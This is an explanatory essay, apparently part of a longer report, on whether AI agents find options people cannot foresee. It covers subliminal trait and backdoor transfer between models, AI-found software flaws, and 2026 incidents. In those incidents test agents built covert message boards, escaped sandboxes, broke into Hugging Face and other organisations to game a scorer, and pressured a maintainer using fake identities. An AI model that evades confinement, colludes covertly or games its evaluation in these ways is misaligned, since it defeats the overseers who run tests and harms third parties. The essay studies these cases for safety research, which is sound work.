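Radio engineers often need a piece of patterned metal that handles waves in a particular way. Calculating what a given pattern will do is fairly easy, but finding a pattern that produces a desired effect is much harder. *Progress on intelligent metasurfaces for signal relay, transmitter, and processor* reviews this problem for metasurfaces, thin sheets covered in small elements that redirect radio waves. Engineers traditionally ran huge numbers of simulations guided by experience, which was so slow that they were limited to small, simple structures. A trained network can instead learn from examples how patterns relate to their effects, without a theory of why each pattern works.

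In 2024, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University applied the idea to radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. Designers normally start from familiar shapes and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton method allows almost any arrangement of metal, uses a neural network to predict how each will behave, and searches for one that meets the specification. It produces designs in minutes, and many of the shapes look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said people can't really understand the designs, but they can work better than conventional ones. He also said human designers still have to correct some faulty results.

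People know the physics here but lack a short explanation of why the layouts work. The equations that govern radio waves are well over a century old, and an engineer can use a standard simulator to confirm that a strange-looking layout should work before building it, though the simulation won't explain why. A full simulation can also catch layouts that the search picked only because the network overestimated their performance. Thompson's tone discriminator, by contrast, never worked in simulation.

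A good design gives the network's users a new way to act, but not the network itself. Users also take on some risk if they check only what they specified. Engineers know what the parts of a conventional component do, so they can guess how it might malfunction outside its normal range. With a random-looking layout, someone has to think of each condition and test it.

### Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

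Subliminal learning is a regularity in language models themselves. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure, which they largely repeat:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, saying that it loves cats.
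2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of these replies.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal far more than it did before. This happened in the original experiments with several OpenAI models and one open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

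#### Why a shared starting point helps

A simple version of the theoretical argument explains why the subject of the data may not matter. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *T* to them. For any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by approximately *JT*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each parameter.

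The student now takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training penalizes squared differences, that step is

*S* = *c* *J*ᵀ*JT*

where *c* is a small positive number and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is

*T* · *S* = *c* × |*JT*|²

This is a constant times a squared length, so it can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student's parameters never move against the teacher's change, and they move partly along it if the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed at all. If the teacher got its trait through one small step that directly increased some measure of cat-loving, the student's step will tend to increase that measure too.

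The argument depends on the shared starting point because *T* is a change to particular parameters, and the same parameters have different effects in a model with different starting values. The argument also covers only one small step on the teacher's exact outputs, while in practice students are trained for many steps on sampled numbers. It makes the effect plausible but can't be used to predict which traits will transfer or how strongly.

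#### What carries the signal

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes two of several more specific mechanisms that researchers have proposed. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Excluding those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern.

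Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and results from LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In one test, training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised how often a student model named wolves from 9% to 50%. The rate fell to 13% when they removed the default system prompt from the test questions. The effect was weaker with larger or smaller add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

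Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They obtained transfer while training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open model, so LoRA isn't necessary. They also compared many pairs of models with different histories. As controls, they trained students on numbers from models without the animal preference. The table shows how many of the other students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical gain among those that were.

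| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

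The gains exclude unsuccessful students, so they overstate the effect in the lower rows. Even so, a statistical test showed that the successes in every row were very unlikely to be due to chance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting parameters for transfer to occur. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a strict rule, but shared starting parameters are still a good guide to where strong transfer occurs.

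Part of the signal may also be simpler than people thought. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher model used each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but between 5% and 36% in OLMo. In earlier tests on chat models, similar scrambling removed most of the effect. So for some models, much of the signal would be visible in a bar chart of the numbers, although nobody would know from the chart that it meant "elephant".

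#### From favourite animals to cheating

Later experiments have extended the range of traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 colour preferences and found that some teachers' traits lead students to favour related colours. Dubiński and colleagues tried three traits with more bearing on safety:

- **A new skill.** They taught a model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no training text could have described. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs. The teacher explained 92%, and a simple linear formula 27%. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. With ordinary text it picked up the format of the answers but not the skill.
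- **A hidden trigger.** They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.
- **A tendency to cheat.** They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it hacked a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers.

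Unlike the retinal networks, these students changed in how they acted as well as in what they could predict, and a careful reader of their training data could not have foreseen how. The link between a trait and a choice of numbers was unknown in the ordinary sense that nobody had measured it, but until 2025 AI developers also had little reason to suspect that such links could pass a trait on.

No model in these experiments used the channel on purpose. The teachers' traits changed their numbers as a side effect. Nothing rewarded the teachers for what their students learned, so one of the conditions for an optimizer to rely on a channel was missing. That could change if developers repeatedly trained new models on the outputs of old ones and kept the best-performing lineages. A model that knew about the effect might also try to use it deliberately, but it would first have to work out which outputs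 produce which traits.

### Claims of scientific discovery

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction. CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists adapted into the best-known gene-editing tool, first attracted attention as an unusual repeating pattern in DNA.

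Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how biologists asked AI agents to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes from a huge database, and Anthropic then narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Nobody yet knows what this system does, and the work has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing", while other scientists considered it early and incremental.

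A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had also used Claude extensively for that research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its work with the model. If his account is correct, the fact was new to the scientific literature but already known to some people. The agents could still have found it independently, since two groups can find the same pattern in the same public data.

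Scripps News compares his complaint to those mathematicians made after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem. A proof can show that a result is true, but not whether somebody had already worked out the main idea. Showing that no human knew a fact also requires ruling out unpublished work, which is rarely possible.

The enzyme finding has not yet given the agents a new way to act, because the function of the DNA pattern is still unknown. If laboratory tests show that the system can edit genes, people will have a new tool, as will any agent with access to a laboratory equipped to use it.

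## What unknown flaws have AI systems found in computers, and have they used them?

An agent that works through a computer can often do more than its operators intended, and any flaw in a chip or program is a possible unmodelled channel. Language models have become good at finding flaws in software. In 2026, some agents under test used such flaws, along with much simpler weaknesses, to get into other organisations' systems.

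### Two channels that people found in ordinary chips

Humans discovered the best-known hardware channels of recent decades, in chips that were already in wide use. Computers run many programs at once and rely on memory protection to ensure that each program can change only its own data. This protection depends on an assumption stated in *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017), that accessing one memory address should not alter data at another.

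Rowhammer breaks that assumption. A computer's main memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. The chip opens a row to read it, then closes it, and refreshes all the charges at regular intervals because they leak away. If a program makes the chip open and close the same row enough times between refreshes, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, changing data that the program has no permission to touch.

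*RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the researchers who described this in 2014, reports that 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, from three manufacturers, had the fault. The earliest faulty module dated from 2010. Operating systems have relied on memory protection since the 1960s, so the assumption was about half a century old. It may well have been true for most of that time. Memory cells interfere with each other more as manufacturers make them smaller, so a designer's model that was accurate for one generation of chips could be wrong for the next.

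The researchers recall in *Retrospective* (2023) that they already knew of a similar disturbance in flash memory and wanted to know how common it was in main memory. They had built a test rig around an FPGA, the kind of rewirable chip that Thompson used, and began looking in the summer of 2012. They claim to be first only in the academic literature, so engineers at the manufacturers may already have known about the effect.

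Spectre concerns speculative execution. A processor often reaches a decision in a program before it has the data needed to make it. It guesses the outcome, carries on, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. *SoK* (2021) explains that discarding the work removes only the effects a programmer can see, although designers had treated the work as if it had never happened. The processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, keeps whatever the discarded work loaded into it. Cached data arrives faster than other data, so a program can use timing to learn what the processor accessed, and can sometimes infer a secret from that.

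*Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrates the effect with an attacking program that could read a test program's entire memory. It adds that code on a web page could use the effect to get past a browser's **sandbox**, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. Mainstream processors had worked speculatively since the mid-1990s, so the assumption lasted more than twenty years. Specialists knew about speculation and cache timing but had not realized what the two made possible together.

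A confined program could use Spectre to read data it should not have access to, and Rowhammer to change such data. Both flaws were present for years in machines that thousands of engineers understood well.

### A learning program that explores cache timing

People have since automated part of this work. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) describes an earlier system, AutoCAT, as the first to use reinforcement learning to explore attacks based on cache timing. In AutoCAT, an agent plays a guessing game in which it has to work out which memory address a victim program uses. The agent can read a location and time the response, which shows whether the data was in the cache. It can also clear a line of the cache, let the victim run, or make its guess, which ends the episode. The system tracks how often the guesses are right.

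A neural network estimates how much reward each action will lead to, given what the agent has done and observed so far. The method doesn't need to be told how the cache is organised, so it can explore different cache designs without people working out a new attack for each.

AutoCAT finds ways to use a known channel. Its designers gave the agent a timer because they knew that timing reveals what is in a cache, and they rewarded it for guessing correctly. The agent could find a sequence of actions that no human had thought of, but it has only four actions, which give it little chance of finding an unrelated effect. Layzell's search, however, produced radios even though nobody had asked for them.

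### Software flaws that language models have found

Language models can look for flaws more freely, because they can read and run code and guess what might be wrong with it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability the software's maintainers do not know about.

In an early case, Google reported in November 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025.

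In April 2026 Anthropic said a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners so that they could fix their own software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Mozilla's count is better evidence than Anthropic's own totals because Mozilla is responsible for Firefox and agreed that the flaws needed fixing.

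Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By May 22 the results stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities of any severity | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those of the 6,202 that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed findings that were real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed findings that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

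The first row counts candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked whether it is a real flaw.

### How much of the work do people do?

People choose which software to scan and do most of the work after the model produces a finding. Someone at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms normally reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then have to design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. By May, the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

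Outside observers have doubts about these figures. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, thinks many news outlets repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the shortage of patches strange and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. It also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but offers no comparison.

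In September, Garrity checked Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of the security company VulnCheck (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Among flaws whose severity both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in them. In one well-documented case, of five reports about curl, a common tool for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms.

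Garrity takes the withdrawals as a reason to question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings are real. The ledger can't settle this, because another 2,096 reports were still waiting for a confirmed fix, and withdrawing a bad report may take less time than repairing a real flaw. A maintainer may also reject a finding that a reviewer counted as real, because the project never promised to protect against that kind of misuse.

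By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. In May it had said that patches were scarce partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public. That still applies to recent reports but not to the older ones, so the other explanation, that maintainers are overloaded, looks stronger.

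A flaw that is new to a program's maintainers may already be known to someone else. Garrity found 18 entries that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had evidently found some of the same flaws. Criminals and intelligence agencies also look for vulnerabilities and have good reasons to keep them secret. Even so, probably nobody knew about many of these flaws, given how many there are and how long some had survived. As with the loose floorboard, specialists can usually understand and reproduce the problem once they have the report.

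### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of this work took place with permission. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must develop a working exploit for a specified vulnerability in a program. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", data that it should be able to reach only by using the exploit.

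OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes that were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package store, which ran a product called Artifactory. Every sandbox could reach the store, and the store could fetch packages from outside.

This arrangement contained two channels that the designers had not planned for, one between agents and one to the internet. OpenAI's technical report traces the channel between agents to May, during training. On May 8 an agent needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package store and failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent deliberately left a note in the store, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents began to find such notes and leave their own. They did not need a vulnerability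 to create this covert channel, because writing to the store was an ordinary function of the software and OpenAI had given them shared credentials that allowed it.

By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. In late June, security staff traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff said it didn't need to be stopped. The agents had meanwhile exploited a new flaw to gain administrator access to the store. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI discovered this access and took the store offline. It blocked the paths it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7.

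The repairs held for about a day. On July 8 agents began passing messages in folder names, and they reached the internet again through a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials left in a public dataset. Between July 11 and July 13 they used those credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own commands on 41 of its data-processing workers. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

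The people involved therefore knew about the message board before the break-in, though OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. Designers can fail to account for a channel even after some of their colleagues have seen it in use.

### What were the agents looking for?

The first explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. OpenAI's August report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

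METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, came to a different view after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

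Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, because the specified vulnerability could not produce a working exploit. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how flags were generated and could calculate the flag for any task without having to steal it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they began several joint projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. One of these led to the attack on Hugging Face, because records of other ExploitGym runs might have shown how the scorer worked.

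The agents attacked another company to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. A calculated flag would have been enough, but the agents were mistaken about how they were scored.

For the July attack, METR's explanation seems more convincing than the theory about stolen answers because it accounts for why agents that already had their flags kept going. METR looked almost entirely at July 7 to July 13, while OpenAI's report also covers the May training runs, when agents did search for missing files. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own. METR's account may have gaps because it relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them.

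According to METR, the agents left confinement to learn how to raise their score. They would have been unlikely to find such a route by blind trial and error, but they could plan, and they planned to use the outside world as a source of information about the scorer.

The impossible tasks had a large effect. OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

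(93% / 198) ÷ (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board, so persistence probably contributed too. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original code, copied the code and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that led to the model. So by July, trial and error had already made the agents more likely to look for a way round obstacles, and planning let them apply the habit to a new one.

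Working together also widened the search, because agents could try experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a test after the event, it found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This suggests that such behaviour would be much rarer in ordinary use, but OpenAI ran the test itself.

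### Test environments with open internet access

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

Anthropic mistakenly told the agents they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the connection was open, so the agents did not have to break out to reach real systems. Each agent had to find a flag on another machine. When they came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise and got in using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

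Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.
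- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. This is reasonable for most of the behaviour, because the agents had false information and were told to attack. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real system. The newest model behaved best, but six runs across three different tasks can't establish a trend.

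The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

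In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. As at OpenAI, separate runs became connected through a place where they could all leave things.

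In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. AISI does not think this fully explains the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. It found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, and its agents did not try to escape their sandbox. AISI had left internet access open because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

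### What kinds of flaw did the agents use?

Each incident combined several weaknesses, so it makes more sense to classify the steps than the incidents.

| What the agents used | Where | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A shared package store as a message board | OpenAI | An ordinary function whose use the designers overlooked |
| Flaws in the package store that led to the internet | OpenAI | Flaws new to the maintainers |
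| Login credentials exposed on the internet | Hugging Face | Known weakness |
| Flaws in how servers processed datasets | Hugging Face | Software flaws, apparently new to the company |
| A published flaw in the Linux operating system | OpenAI, on July 19 | Known weakness |
| An open internet connection | Anthropic's tests | Misconfiguration |
| Weak passwords and unprotected services | Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Known weakness |
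| Permitted internet access, used to deceive people | AISI's tests | Known technique that the designers did not expect, with faulty prompts in some runs |

The flaws in the package store are the best candidates for facts unknown to humans. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, which develops the software, and worked with it to reproduce them and test the patches. JFrog's engineers had not known about the flaws but could confirm them, so the flaws do not reach the third grade of surprise.

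None of the reports by OpenAI, METR, Anthropic and AISI describes an agent using a physical effect unknown to people, or any physical effect comparable to Rowhammer or Spectre. The agents used software, credentials, network connections and people. This is fairly good evidence that the main steps involved no such effect, because a command that succeeded for no apparent reason would probably have stood out in the transcripts. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the agents' activity, because there was too much for people to read and the reviewers were not looking for unusual physics.

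The agents also had little need for such an effect. Finding one would have taken many careful measurements, while a working password was available in a public dataset. Better software security would remove some of the easy routes and make hardware channels more attractive. Even then, an agent would probably try Rowhammer or Spectre before searching for a new channel, because people have published detailed descriptions of both.

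## Will a more knowledgeable agent always have options we cannot foresee?

The agents that got into other organisations' systems in 2026 used weaknesses that people either knew about or could confirm once they saw them. But some AI safety theorists argue that an agent that knows much more than people do will have options that nobody would recognise as workable, so nobody can safely say what it can't do. The argument combines claims about the world, about human knowledge and about learning, and some of these have much better support than others.

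### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky's pages on Arbital give the argument in scattered pieces, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Real settings are rich, so their known rules don't let people place firm limits on what an agent can achieve in them.
2. People's knowledge of these settings is incomplete.
3. A better learner will find out things about them that people don't know.
4. Some of that knowledge will open up useful options that people would not recognise as workable.
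5. A list of the options people can think of therefore gives no safe upper limit on what the agent can do.

Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, applies the same reasoning to checking an AI's plans. It argues that a plan's important effects depend on the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting the plan whether those effects will be good. The essay adds that any plan for something people can't already do must use a fact they don't know, even if it is only the fact that these actions lead to that result. This is true, but the combination of a safe also counts as an unknown fact in that minimal sense.

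Nobody in this debate claims that a more knowledgeable agent *always* has options we cannot foresee. Arbital accepts that strong uncontainability can't hold in every domain, because no agent can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe on paper.

### Are real settings rich?

Arbital claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things. Its example is a chess game across a real table, where a player can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or shoot someone. Because "almost all" and "could be" are vague, Arbital proposes a working threshold of assigning a probability of at least 1/3 to any superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as simple as those of an imaginary machine it describes. That machine looks for proofs of statements that people chose in advance, using the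 Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A separate checker examines the proof and outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it.

Arbital doesn't derive the figure of 1/3. The figure makes most sense as a rule of caution, since few people would rely on a barrier with a one-in-three chance of failing. It also concerns only ordinary uncontainability, in which people can't survey all of an agent's options. The chess example supports the same modest claim. People wrote the list, and they would recognise nearly everything on it as a way to win. The example shows that the rules of chess don't limit what can happen in a room, but it doesn't show that an agent would need any fact unknown to humans.

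A causal connection between two things also isn't enough to give an agent an option. Arbital notes that a pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational effect on the Moon, but one that doesn't seem usefully controllable. Holding a 100-gram pebble a metre higher for a whole year would move the Moon by less than a millionth of the width of a proton. A setting can contain countless connections like this and still offer an agent very little. It is rich in the useful sense only if it contains effects that are strong enough to matter and that the agent can steer. Evolved circuits and Rowhammer show that ordinary electronics contains some of these effects.

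### How much everyday physics is left to discover?

If people already know all the relevant laws, an agent can't surprise them with a new one. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that people very probably do know all the laws relevant to everyday life, including chemistry, biology and technology.

His argument depends on modern theories specifying where they apply, which older theories did not do. Newton's law of gravity worked well for the planets, but nothing in it indicated whether it would fail for strong gravity, for weak gravity or at high speeds, and physicists could find out only by testing each case. The best current account of the known particles and forces, which Carroll calls the Core Theory, is an effective field theory. Such theories specify where they apply, usually in terms of the energy of the particles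 involved. If the basic principles of quantum mechanics and relativity hold, and influences act locally, a theory that works up to some energy should also work in untested situations below it.

Physicists have tested the Core Theory far beyond everyday energies, measured here in electron volts, a unit suited to single particles.

| Process | Energy per particle (electron volts) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
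| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Fusion of two forms of hydrogen | 18 million |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 1 billion |
| Collisions that physicists have explored thoroughly | 100 billion |

The theory could still be incomplete. For example, the known particles might behave slightly differently from what physicists think. But such corrections should shrink as the energy falls, and should be at least ten billion times smaller at the energies of chemistry than at the highest energies tested.

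There might also be particles or forces that nobody has found. But if an unknown particle can push on an electron, the theory implies that colliding electrons with their antiparticles can produce it. Such experiments rule out unknown particles up to about 40 times as heavy as a proton, unless they interact with ordinary matter even more weakly than neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with an atom in the body. Much heavier particles could exist unnoticed, but if each had a mass of 100 billion electron volts, there could be only about three per litre of space, because any more would outweigh dark matter.

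An undiscovered force between larger objects would have to be extremely weak too. At distances of a millimetre or more, experiments limit it to less than a thousandth the strength of gravity. Between two one-gram components a centimetre apart, such a force would be less than the weight of a bacterium.

This is strong evidence that an AI in a data centre could not reach the outside world through some undiscovered force, though Carroll does not call it proof. One loophole he mentions is a force that appears only when particles are in certain arrangements, so that a brain might produce it but a melon would not. As far as he knows, nobody has looked into this carefully, and he sees little reason to. This loophole would be the most relevant one for a machine that could arrange matter in new ways, but there is no evidence that such a force exists.

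The Fermi paradox is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The universe has had billions of years to produce other civilisations, yet people have seen no sign of any. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, civilisations from a much larger region could have reached Earth by now, and their absence would be harder to explain. However, there may be no other civilisations. Their apparent absence also has no bearing on small effects, such as an unknown way to leak a few bits from a computer, because astronomers would not notice aliens using them.

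### Will the future surprise us as the past did?

Arbital also argues by induction from history. People in the 10th century could not have worked out how to contain people from the 20th, though both had the same kind of brain. Arbital argues that there is likewise no reason to think the present generation is the first to know the true laws of the universe.

The answer depends on which inventions one counts. There is no sign that we are running out of inventions that people a few generations earlier would not have understood from a drawing, but technologies that use a newly discovered particle or force seem to have stopped appearing decades ago. According to Carroll, the last such discovery that technology put to use was arguably the pion, in 1947. Later technology, including quantum computing, has relied on more sophisticated ways of manipulating particles and forces that physicists already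 knew.

The comparison with the 10th century also leaves out how the later knowledge arose. People acquired it through centuries of experiments, instruments and shared records, not just by thinking harder about what was known in the 10th century. So the induction is good evidence that knowledge gives people new options, but much weaker evidence that a single confined agent could quickly acquire a comparable lead.

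New laws of physics may have stopped mattering to technology, but existing laws have continued to produce surprises, so knowing them offers little comfort. A physicist in 1950 knew the laws that govern electrons in a modern memory chip but could not have predicted Rowhammer. Engineers in the 1990s missed Spectre even though they designed the processors it affects.

### Knowing the laws and knowing the device

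Carroll's conclusion is compatible with this. He says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that people understand everything built on top of the particles, and that particle physics does little to explain psychology or economics. Thompson's tone discriminator is a small example, since experts could not fully explain it even though it probably obeyed every known law of physics.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible interactions. A device with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that might affect each other and about 166 million groups of three. A modern chip has billions of transistors. Designers can't check all the combinations, so they adopt rules meant to keep most components from affecting each other and assume the rules work. An agent can learn something useful by finding an exception to these rules, even if it discovers no new physics.

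This reply to Carroll gives a reason to expect unforeseen side effects, but not unlimited power. The laws of physics limit what a device can do, no matter how complicated it is. For example, Arbital concedes that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, while chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around them. The fusion reaction in the table releases about five million times the energy of a carbon bond, and an ingenious sequence of reagents won't make up that difference.

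However, physics limits methods much more tightly than it limits goals. Someone who can't make gold can still buy it. Conservation of energy prevents a computer drawing 500 watts from giving out more than that for long, so it can't melt through a thick steel wall in a second. That limit still allows a short message to an accomplice, which takes hardly any energy.

### How much could a better learner find out?

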